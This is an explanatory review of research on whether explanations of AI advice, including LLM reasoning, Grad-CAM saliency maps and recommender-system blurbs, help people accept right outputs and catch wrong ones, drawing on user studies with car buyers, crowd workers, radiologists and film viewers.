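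The evidence is still thin. The 0.30 is based on 24 results, and its margin of error runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. When Berger and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies, one at a time, the effect of feedback kept the same direction. The two teams also seem to have counted differently, since Vaccaro and colleagues list 142 results with explanations and Berger and colleagues list 172.

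Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they were right. Participants who saw explanations did better than either people or AI alone, but those who saw only the AI's confidence did just as well. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly support combining explanations with feedback. It had 11 conditions with explanations across its three tasks, so it could account for nearly half of the 24 results.

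### The used-car experiment

Mishra and colleagues recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria with experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant looked at 16 listings, with photographs and specifications, and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had supplied the right answers. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose listings so that the model was right 75 per cent of the time.

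Half of the participants saw written explanations of the advice. Half also saw two extra verdicts, one that the AI had based on the photographs alone and one that it had based on the specifications alone. These two choices gave four groups of 60, who made the following shares of right decisions:

| Advice | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 63.9% | 2.1 points |
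| Overall verdict and two separate verdicts | 63.1% | 66.9% | 3.8 points |

Mishra and colleagues call this share appropriate reliance, and explanations increased it. The increase was only just statistically significant, on a one-sided test. It came from cases where the AI was right, where explanations raised acceptance of the advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When the AI was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

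These figures correspond to a *d′* of about 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, so in both conditions participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong. In their own test, Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently.

Explanations can raise accuracy without helping people spot errors because an accurate AI gives much more right advice than wrong. In a task with two possible answers, if the AI's accuracy is *a*, then

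change in accuracy = *a* × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − *a*) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice).

For the explanations, this gives 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 3 percentage points, which matches the average of the two gains in the table.

The effect of the separate verdicts on decision accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. The verdicts raised acceptance of right advice by 4.9 percentage points and of wrong advice by 6.1 points. With an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by about 2 points, although this was not statistically significant. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

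Participants put too much weight on agreement between the two separate verdicts. When the verdicts agreed, showing them reduced the rate at which participants correctly overrode wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. The researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no sign that the advice was right. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing.

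All four groups were less accurate than the AI, which was right in 75 per cent of cases. Across the experiment, participants overrode right advice in 20.8 per cent of cases and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so an override was about twice as likely to cause a mistake as to correct one.

### Explanations for wrong advice

A wrong output often comes with a sensible explanation. GPT-5.1 gave a reason for every verdict on the cars, including the wrong ones, and the researcher in the Bansal experiment deliberately wrote a good argument for every wrong answer. If the reasons for right and wrong advice are equally convincing, reading them can't help people decide which advice to reject.

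Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect outputs in particular. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer, but those who don't know the subject may believe a coherent argument for a wrong one.

Knowing the subject seems to help people override wrong advice. In the used-car experiment, the odds that participants would do so rose by about 18 per cent for each standard deviation increase in their knowledge of cars. The researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers, so the experiment does not show how much better a professional would do.

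The meta-analyses are less clear about differences between users. In the 2024 data, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and non-experts, or between crowd workers and other participants. In their 2026 data, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Both results are about AI help in general, so they don't show whether experts or novices benefit more from explanations.

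### When the AI is much more accurate than its user

People seem to make the best use of AI when they are better at the task than it is. In the 2024 meta-analysis, when people alone beat the AI alone, the two together beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, people with AI still beat people alone by 0.74 but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In one such experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

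The gap in accuracy between an AI and its user can now be very large, even when the user is a professional. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported a study in *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

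Those scores limit how much a physician could add by choosing between the AI's diagnosis and their own. Suppose that the AI and the physician make their mistakes independently. The expected results for 100 cases are:

| Cases | Only the AI is right | Only the physician is right | Best possible score together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 53 | 6 | 89 |
| More typical emergencies | 42 | 9 | 89 |

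On the very hard cases, a physician who always knew which diagnosis was right would raise the score from 83 to 89. A physician who overrode the AI at random would lose almost nine right diagnoses for each one gained. The highest achievable score is probably below 89, because a case that is hard for the AI is often hard for the physician too.

With an AI this accurate, an explanation that simply persuades physicians to accept its diagnosis would probably improve their results. But a hospital could get at least as much improvement by telling physicians to accept the diagnosis unless they had a specific reason not to. An explanation would be more useful than that rule only if it helped physicians find the few cases in which the AI is wrong.

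Those few cases may still be worth looking for. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person can be useful alongside a more accurate AI if they prevent rare but very serious errors. Like the loan officer, the physician may also have information that the AI lacks, such as that the patient has stopped taking a prescribed drug. A physician with doubts can also delay choosing between the two diagnoses. If another test is cheap and safe, ordering it can make sense even when the AI is probably right.

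A more accurate AI also makes it harder to measure whether explanations help people catch errors. Each participant in the used-car experiment saw 16 listings, and the AI was wrong about four of them. If the AI were right 83 per cent of the time, each participant would see fewer than three errors on average, so researchers would need many more participants or much longer sessions.

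## Image recognition and medical imaging

Participants in the used-car experiment got explanations in words, but when the input is an image, the explanation is more often a saliency map. Images became a main setting for this research partly because image models are especially opaque. An image classifier, which gives a picture a label such as "cat", combines thousands of individually meaningless pixels using millions of learned numbers.

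Saliency maps are also easy to make and to show. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used method that needs no retraining and takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass through the model. Making a map by covering each patch of the image in turn and rerunning the model typically takes at least ten times as much computing. Anyone can lay the map over the original image and see at once what it marks. *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) argues that methods for explaining image models often reflect what researchers can build more than what users need.

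### How Grad-CAM draws a map

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional neural networks, which look for simple patterns in a picture, such as edges, and combine them layer by layer into more complex ones, such as ears. For each pattern, the network produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the pattern appears in each part of the picture. To draw a map for the label "tiger cat", Grad-CAM goes through five steps:

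1. Run the picture through the network and take its score for "tiger cat", *y*.
2. Calculate how fast *y* would change if each cell of each feature map in the last convolutional layer rose slightly.
3. Average these rates of change over all the cells of a feature map. The average is that pattern's weight for "tiger cat".
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results together, and replace negative numbers with zero.
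5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the picture and colour it.

If *A*ₖ is the feature map for pattern *k* and αₖ is its weight, the fourth step gives

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ).

Suppose the picture shows a cat beside a dog, and only two patterns matter for the cat's map: pointed ears, with a weight of 0.5, and drooping jowls, with a weight of −0.3. In a cell over the cat's head, the ears have a strength of 4 and the jowls 0, so the map's value is 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the cell lights up. In a cell over the dog's face, the ears have a strength of 1 and the jowls 5. The sum is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which becomes zero, so the cell stays dark. A map for "boxer", the dog's breed, would weight the patterns differently and light up the dog instead.

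The map is coarse. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had grids of 14 by 14 cells, so in a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. At that resolution, the map can show where a cat is but not pick out its stripes. For finer detail, they multiplied the map by the output of an older method, Guided Backpropagation, which draws sharp outlines, and called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

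### Finding a shortcut and judging one label

Developers use saliency maps to look for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a model to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but scored only 82 per cent on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps showed that the model relied on faces and hairstyles, and it mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, the retrained model scored 90 per cent on a more balanced test.

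In this case, the maps gave the developers a reason to count the men and women in the data, but they could not prove that the model had learned gender, because a face also shows age and expression. Developers can look for a pattern across hundreds of maps and check their suspicions against pictures whose correct labels they know.

A user who has to accept or reject one label has only one saliency map and doesn't know the correct answer. If a model labels a fox "dog", a good map will mark the fox, because its ears and muzzle led the model to choose "dog". The user can then tell that the model didn't base the label on the grass, but not whether it mistook a fox for a dog.

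In a more extreme example, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99 per cent and "tiger cat" and "boxer" almost none. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the right animals. The researchers take this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to tampering, but it also means that a map can look sensible for a label to which the model gives almost no probability.

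In another of their experiments, 54 crowd workers compared Guided Grad-CAM maps from two models and rated the more accurate model as more reliable, by an average of 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2. This suggests that maps can help people choose between models. It doesn't show that maps help people spot a wrong label, because the researchers used only pictures that both models had labelled correctly.

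### Testing whether a map depends on the model

A saliency map can mark the right object without depending on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without access to the model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the traced outlines.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map explains a model. In the first, they replaced the model's learned numbers with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that explains the model should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new model on them. This model can memorise its training pictures, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. They point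 out that if an explanation stayed the same after someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, it could not have been explaining the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did the simplest method, which marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the score. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed even after the researchers randomised the whole network. With other methods, the numbers in the maps changed, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that some maps of a handwritten zero looked sensible even though the model had been trained on random labels.

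Guided Grad-CAM's failure suggests that its maps may hardly depend on what a model has learned. If so, the crowd workers who used them to pick out the more accurate model may have noticed differences that came from the two networks' designs.

Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. It means that a map responds to what the model has learned, but the map may still rank the parts of the picture incorrectly. Selvaraju and colleagues checked the ranking by covering patches of each picture and measuring how much the model's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM maps was 0.254, where 1 would mean both put the patches in the same order. This was better than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, but it is still weak agreement between two reasonable measures of what mattered to the model.

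Researchers still use the randomisation test on newer kinds of network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches, and reports that randomising the network considerably changed its saliency maps.

### Testing maps on people

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay people whether a model's labels were right. Half judged pictures from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 categories, and half judged pictures of dogs labelled by breed. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the model's confidence score. Some also saw a saliency map, and others saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label. One group's map came from a program that marks the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier.

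| Shown with the label and confidence score | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map from another method, Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference to either group. The similar pictures gave the best results on ImageNet but made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues explain that if a model labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet, a user can see that the lorikeets in the training pictures have quite different colours. But the wrong breed of dog may look almost identical to the right one, so the similar pictures seem to confirm the wrong label.

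The model mislabelled two thirds of the pictures in this experiment, and the researchers had tampered with half of those to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also calculated results for untampered pictures, weighting easy and hard ones by how often they occur. On ImageNet, people with only the confidence score then judged 84.8 per cent of labels correctly, compared with roughly 87 to 89 per cent for people with maps. This is the best result for maps in the study, but it includes a map made without using the classifier. People who saw that map tended to reject more labels, which helped them catch mistakes, so at least their gain did not come from understanding the model.

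*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared saliency maps with other visual explanations in 19 small studies with a total of 950 crowd workers. Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce saliency maps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree instead match parts of the picture, such as a wing, to parts of training pictures. In one task, workers saw a picture of a bird and an explanation of the model's prediction, and said whether they thought the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that workers had to use the explanation.

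| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed most predictions, correct or not. The Grad-CAM figures correspond to a *d′* of about 0.15, which is close to 0, the value for someone who can't tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

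In a second task, workers saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, each for a different species, and had to say which species was correct and which the model had chosen. When the model was wrong, the maps helped workers identify its choice, which they did 53.6 per cent of the time, but barely helped them identify the correct species, which they did 26.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

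This study has no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether a map is better than a label alone. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that the study treats ProtoPNet and similar methods unfairly by hiding the strength of each match and asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale.

Kim, Meister and colleagues also asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before people would prefer it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for medium-risk uses such as a supermarket checkout, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. So people wanted explanations more when the risk was higher, even though they had just struggled to use them to spot errors.

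### Experiments with doctors

Doctors know far more about scans than crowd workers know about birds, so they might get more out of a map. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. They rated only eight as having a low risk of bias, partly because they counted any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk.

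In studies with clinicians, saliency maps and similar explanations often improved opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on similar cases or on medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions in several studies. One experiment with 35 neurosurgeons measured the effect of a saliency map separately from that of the AI's advice. The surgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's advice, and 88.5 per cent with the advice and a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

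Written explanations have had a better result. In an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023:

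- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation

Radiologists given the step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those given a single diagnosis. The 7.2-point difference is much larger than the average effect of explanations across tasks.

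But the advice itself differed between the groups, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got 80 per cent of the 20 cases right this way, compared with 75 per cent when it gave a single diagnosis, a difference of one case. A radiologist who accepted every diagnosis would therefore have gained 5 points without reading the explanation. The step-by-step group still did better in a statistical model that took account of whether the advice was right. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference.

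Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped radiologists find and correct the AI's mistakes, but their figures on wrong advice don't clearly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30 per cent of the time when it came with a step-by-step explanation, and 25 to 31 per cent of the time when it came with little or no explanation. When given the list of five diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 63 to 80 per cent of the time. These percentages are rough because each group saw only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and not always the same ones. Still, they suggest that the step-by-step explanation mainly helped radiologists accept right answers, much as explanations did for people in the used-car experiment.

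There is little good evidence on whether specialists and non-specialists respond differently to explanations. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for differences in experience and expertise, the step-by-step group still clearly outperformed the radiologists working alone, but its lead over the single-diagnosis group was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts given wrong advice made about as many errors as non-experts, even though the experts thought less of the advice. It adds that making models more explainable does not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 per cent, no better than the lay people, but the group was too small to prove much. They were also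 experts in AI, not in the objects pictured, and knowing how Grad-CAM maps work does not help people recognise those objects.

### When people rely on an image label

In many image tasks, nobody relies on the output. People can see whether a picture shows a cooking pot, so they have little use for an ImageNet label except to sort large collections that no one will look through. A phone with face recognition unlocks automatically, so its owner has no label to accept or reject, though they may want to know how to hold the phone.

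Most people can't identify birds unaided. Merlin, an app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, suggests species from photographs and sound recordings. Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 regular users in 2022 and showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation. Many found one kind, saliency maps, too coarse, and a common remark was "It's just highlighting the bird". Fourteen preferred explanations that matched parts of the bird to parts of other pictures, similar to how birders teach one another.

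Seven of the 20 Merlin users interviewed said they would use explanations to decide when to believe the app, while 14 wanted explanations to help them learn to identify birds themselves. Selvaraju and colleagues had suggested that explanations would be used for teaching once AI was much better than people at a task, but these 14 users already wanted them for that purpose. The researchers had no access to Merlin's model and made up the example explanations, so the interviews can't show whether real ones would have worked.

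*Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same users already had ways to check the app. They compared their photographs with Merlin's reference pictures, considered whether the species was common in the area, or asked other birders. Four said they disregarded suggestions they couldn't confirm. The users who depended most on the suggestions were beginners who had no way to judge them. A map over the bird would not have helped these beginners, because they didn't know which markings to look for.

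The stakes of identifying a bird with Merlin are usually low, though a wrong identification can end up in records that scientists use. Researchers asked users to imagine taking a sick bird to a vet who didn't recognise the species and needed to know it to choose a treatment. Some said they would try Merlin but check its answer against other sources. Others doubted that it could identify a bird that a vet couldn't, and one pointed out that it had probably not been trained on pictures of sick birds.

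Medical imaging is the clearest case of reliance, because a doctor may treat a patient based on the output. Doctors are also better able than beginner birders to use a map. If a map highlights a corner of a lung, a radiologist can look there again and may recognise a tumour they had missed, even if the map poorly reflects the model's reasoning. But if the AI wrongly reports no tumour, the map may not give the radiologist any particular place to look.

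## Recommender systems and low-stakes choices

A recommender system rarely has one right output. Many different films could make for a good evening, whereas a scan either shows a tumour or it doesn't. The user is usually the best judge of the output and can also try the item. A mistake tends to do little harm, since a viewer who dislikes a film can switch it off after twenty minutes.

Recommender systems also differ in which reliance mistakes people notice. A viewer who follows a recommendation and watches a bad film knows that evening that it was bad. If she skips a recommended film she would have loved, she will probably never find out, and neither will the streaming service.

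Some recommended items are much harder to try than others. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, sort items by price and by whether people can judge them objectively. Light bulbs are easy to judge and cameras fairly easy, though cameras are expensive and light bulbs are cheap. Films and holidays are matters of taste, and of these only holidays are expensive.

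### Seven aims and one film

Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims that an explanation of a recommendation can have. Suppose a streaming service recommends *The Long Tide*, an invented three-hour drama about a fishing family, to someone who mostly watches thrillers. The service could write a different explanation for each aim:

| Aim | Meaning | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | "People who watched the same thrillers as you also watched this." |
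| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | "You seem to like sea stories. Is that right?" |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | "You enjoyed eight of our last ten suggestions." |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "A slow family drama. The storm lasts ten minutes." |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | "A gripping tale of survival at sea." |
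| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | "Drama, three hours, little dialogue." |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | "Fancy a trip to the coast tonight?" |

An explanation can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. The line about the ten-minute storm helps the viewer choose, but it doesn't explain why the system picked the film. Transparency can also reduce trust. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) describes a study of 341 people using a system that recommended fitness plans. People trusted the recommendations less when the explanation revealed that the system had used their friends' activity on social media.

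The sharpest conflict is between persuading people and helping them choose well. Suppose the viewer reads about four films, rates how much she expects to like each one from 1 to 7, and later watches them all and rates them again:

| Film | Expected after a persuasive explanation | Expected after a plain description | Rating after watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 |
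| D | 5 | 3 | 2 |

If at home she watches any film she expects to rate 5 or higher, she will watch all four after reading the persuasive explanations, but only A and B, the two she enjoys, after reading the plain descriptions. A service that judged explanations by the number of films people started would choose the persuasive ones.

### Ratings before and after trying the item

Bilgic and Mooney (2005) proposed a way to detect this problem, which Tintarev and Masthoff adopted. People rate an item after reading the explanation, try the item, and rate it again. The smaller the gap, the more accurately they judged the item from the explanation. In the example, the persuasive explanations lead the viewer to overestimate the films by 2 points on average. The plain descriptions have an average gap of 0 because she underestimates film A by a point and overestimates film D by a point, and these errors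 cancel. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore also average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their signs, which gives 0.5 for the plain descriptions and 2 for the persuasive explanations.

Participants in Bilgic and Mooney's study read online reviews of the books they rated instead of the books themselves. According to Tintarev and Masthoff, the study found that a bar chart of mostly favourable ratings from other people is likely to make users overestimate an item.

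In their own experiments, Tintarev and Masthoff tested whether explanations work better when they mention the features a person cares about, such as a favourite actor. They chose the items at random, so that the quality of a recommendation algorithm would not affect the results. In three experiments with 33 to 47 participants each, people again read reviews instead of trying the item:

| Items | Explanation | Average gap (lower is better) | Rating of the explanation (out of 7) |
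|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first experiment | General | 1.14 | 2.50 |
| | Personalised | 1.40 | 3.09 |
| Films, second experiment | General | 0.96 | 2.72 |
| | Personalised | 1.33 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | General | 1.14 | 2.38 |
| | Personalised | 1.88 | 3.27 |

People rated the personalised explanations higher each time, but predicted their own later opinion less accurately with them. This difference in accuracy was statistically significant only for cameras. For films, Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that a favourite actor is a poor guide because the same actor can be good in one film and bad in another.

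The camera result has two weaknesses. Of the 370 reviews of the cameras, 326 were favourable, so the second ratings may have been too high. People also said they had no opinion on 16.7 per cent of the cameras with a general explanation, but only 1.6 per cent of those with a personalised one. The gap excludes those answers, which may make the general explanations look better than they were.

Tintarev and Masthoff had expected the bar chart of other buyers' ratings to make people overestimate the cameras. Instead, participants who saw it tended to underestimate them, and some distrusted a chart with no bad ratings.

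In a fourth experiment, 48 people watched short films of 3 to 30 minutes. They could not say how much they would like a film in 35.6 per cent of cases when they knew only its title, and in 15.9 per cent after reading an explanation of a sentence or two. Tintarev and Masthoff conclude from the four experiments that personalising explanations made them less effective, though it may have made users more satisfied.

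### Four decades of explained advice

*A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) covers 217 studies of explanations in expert systems, decision-support systems and recommender systems, found in a search in August 2016. Of these, 190 proposed a way of explaining advice or described a tool that did so, but only 40 of those evaluated the explanations with more than a toy example. The proportion evaluated this way rose from none in the 1980s to 36 per cent in the 2010s. Half of the user studies had 54 participants or fewer.

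Early studies of explanations mostly dealt with rule-based systems like MYCIN. Explanations for collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar tastes liked, appeared only after 2000. Nunes and Jannach report that research on explanations stagnated for a time as rule-based systems declined and researchers concentrated on finding the right recommendation. Collaborative filtering also gave researchers less material for explanations, because "similar people liked it" may be the system's real reason for recommending a film but includes no information about the film itself.

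In the studies Nunes and Jannach reviewed, transparency was the most common aim of explanations, followed by effectiveness. They found no stated aim in 21 of the 190 studies. Researchers evaluated explanations most often for media such as films and music, whereas many of the tools were for health. Much of the evidence about explaining advice therefore comes from choices where a mistake does very little harm.

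Questionnaires were the most common measure in user studies. The second most common was the change in a person's score from before seeing an explanation to after. Nunes and Jannach credit this measure to Bilgic and Mooney, although Bilgic and Mooney defined it differently. The change shows how much the explanation influenced people. To find out whether it made their scores more accurate, researchers need a rating from after people have tried the item.

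### Film explanations written by language models

A language model can write a different explanation for every viewer, but the newest studies still mostly measure how people react before they have seen the film. Feng and colleagues ran an experiment with 759 people in the United States, using GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. One group saw film recommendations without explanations. Another saw general explanations of each film's appeal, and a third saw explanations that linked the film to others the person had watched. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7:

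| Measure | No explanation | General | Linked to viewing history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |
| Understanding, trust and ability to give feedback | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Help in deciding | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |

Explanations linked to viewing history made people more willing to watch the film. General explanations made them less willing than no explanation did, although this drop was no longer significant after Feng and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants. The questions about understanding seem to have been easy to agree with. People who saw no explanation still averaged nearly 5 out of 7 on them, even though one was about whether the text showed the basis for the recommendation.

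Willingness to watch measures persuasion. One man told the interviewers that the films didn't interest him and said, "Felt like I understood the movies weren't for me." The explanations had helped him choose, but his answers would have lowered their score. The model also had data only on which films people had watched. Feng and colleagues warn that it treated this history as a list of favourites, so it could recommend a film because it was similar to one the viewer had hated.

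The experiment probably overstates the effect on ordinary viewers, who can ignore an explanation. Feng and colleagues excluded 642 of the 1,401 people who completed the survey, for reasons such as failing an attention check or answering too fast.

*From latent factors to language* (2025) reports an attempt to make the judgements more realistic. The researchers trained a recommender on film ratings from 440 people, and 326 of them then judged three recommendations each, with explanations written by a language model. They did not ask participants to compare explanations, because doing so would suggest that some must be better than others. But they too measured persuasion, trust and satisfaction by asking people whether they agreed with a statement about each.

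People can also prefer an explanation that has little to do with the real reason for a recommendation. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, used a recommender that finds films by following links in a database. For example, it might recommend *Dark Water* to someone who had watched *Interstellar* because both are dramas. A language model then wrote explanations from different sets of information, and 216 people rated them from 1 to 5 on six qualities:

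| What the model received besides the film's title | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Instructions to write for a lay user and make the system transparent | 3.63 |
| The same instructions and the user's viewing history | 3.57 |
| Instructions to write for a lay user and the viewing history | 3.49 |
| The viewing history alone | 3.49 |
| The links that had led to the recommendation | 3.12 |

The top-rated explanations came from a model that knew nothing about the user's tastes or how the recommender worked, so it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. The lowest-rated explanations were the only ones based on the actual reason for the recommendation. They may have scored low partly because they were short, at about 28 words on average, and people tended to rate longer explanations higher. The actual reason was also often weak. If two films have nothing in common except that they are dramas,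 a viewer who learns this has good reason to be unimpressed, and a low rating may mean that the explanation helped the viewer see how weak the reason was.

Wardatzky and colleagues generated the recommendations for people in an existing dataset, not for the participants, which made invented tastes harder to notice. Someone who has never watched a western would probably object to being told that they love westerns, but they might not object to an invented fondness for "character-driven stories".

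### When people do not want an explanation

In everyday use, people may not want an explanation. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, interviewed 21 people about systems where a mistake does little harm, such as search suggestions. They then had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks. The diarists wanted an explanation in only 7 per cent of entries. The interviews suggest that this was because people could often make sense of a system without an explanation and expected that reading one would not be worth the effort.

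This reasoning can be written as a rule. Reading an explanation is worthwhile if

*q* × *G* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that it leads to a better choice, *G* is how much better that choice is, and *c* is the cost of reading. Suppose an explanation takes five seconds to read and improves one choice in 20. For a search suggestion, a better choice might save ten seconds of retyping, so the average gain is half a second and reading is a waste of time. For a film, a better choice might save the twenty minutes before the viewer gives up, so the average gain is a minute. Both choices are low-stakes, but a bad film takes more effort to discover.

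The diary study is consistent with the claim that people need explanations more as stakes and effort rise, but it can't confirm this because it covered only low-stakes systems. A proper test would also have people keep diaries about high-stakes advice. The nearest evidence is a hypothetical question in the survey by Kim, Meister and colleagues, where people said they would want a larger gain in accuracy before giving up explanations when the risk was higher.

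Stakes are only one part of the rule. For the pilots with a collision warning, *G* is very large, but *q* is close to zero because they should follow the instruction regardless of the explanation. Most of the birdwatchers who used Merlin had little at stake but still wanted explanations because they hoped to learn to identify birds themselves.

A diary of what people want also does not show everything they need. If a persuasive blurb steers a viewer towards a worse film, she has no reason to write down that she wanted an explanation.

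### Jobs, investments and health information

Some recommendations are about choices that people can't easily try out or undo. Taking a recommended job may mean giving up the current one, and it can take months to find out that the new one is a mistake. In earlier work, Tintarev and Masthoff found that a gap between expectation and experience bothered people more when an item was expensive, especially if they had expected too much. Persuasion is therefore most harmful for expensive items, where a seller may also have the most to gain from it. Tintarev and Masthoff cite an experiment in which arguments tailored to a buyer's priorities made people more likely to choose a particular house. The experimenters could not easily find out whether people would have liked the house after buying it.

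For investments and health information, even the rating a user gives afterwards may be a poor guide to quality. A sensible fund can lose money in its first year and a reckless one can do well, so an investor's satisfaction partly reflects luck. A reader may find a health article clear and reassuring even though it is wrong. Health information often has a right answer, so recommending it is more like decision support than like recommending a film, except that the user may lack the expertise to judge it.

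A further problem with job recommendations is that the most serious mistake may be leaving a suitable job off the list. Explaining the listed jobs would not reveal that omission directly, but it can show users the assumptions behind the recommendations. If the explanation is that a user sees warehouse jobs because their profile lists warehouse work, a user who has since qualified as a nurse can correct the profile. Being able to check and correct the system in this way, known as scrutability, matters much more for job recommendations than for a streaming service.

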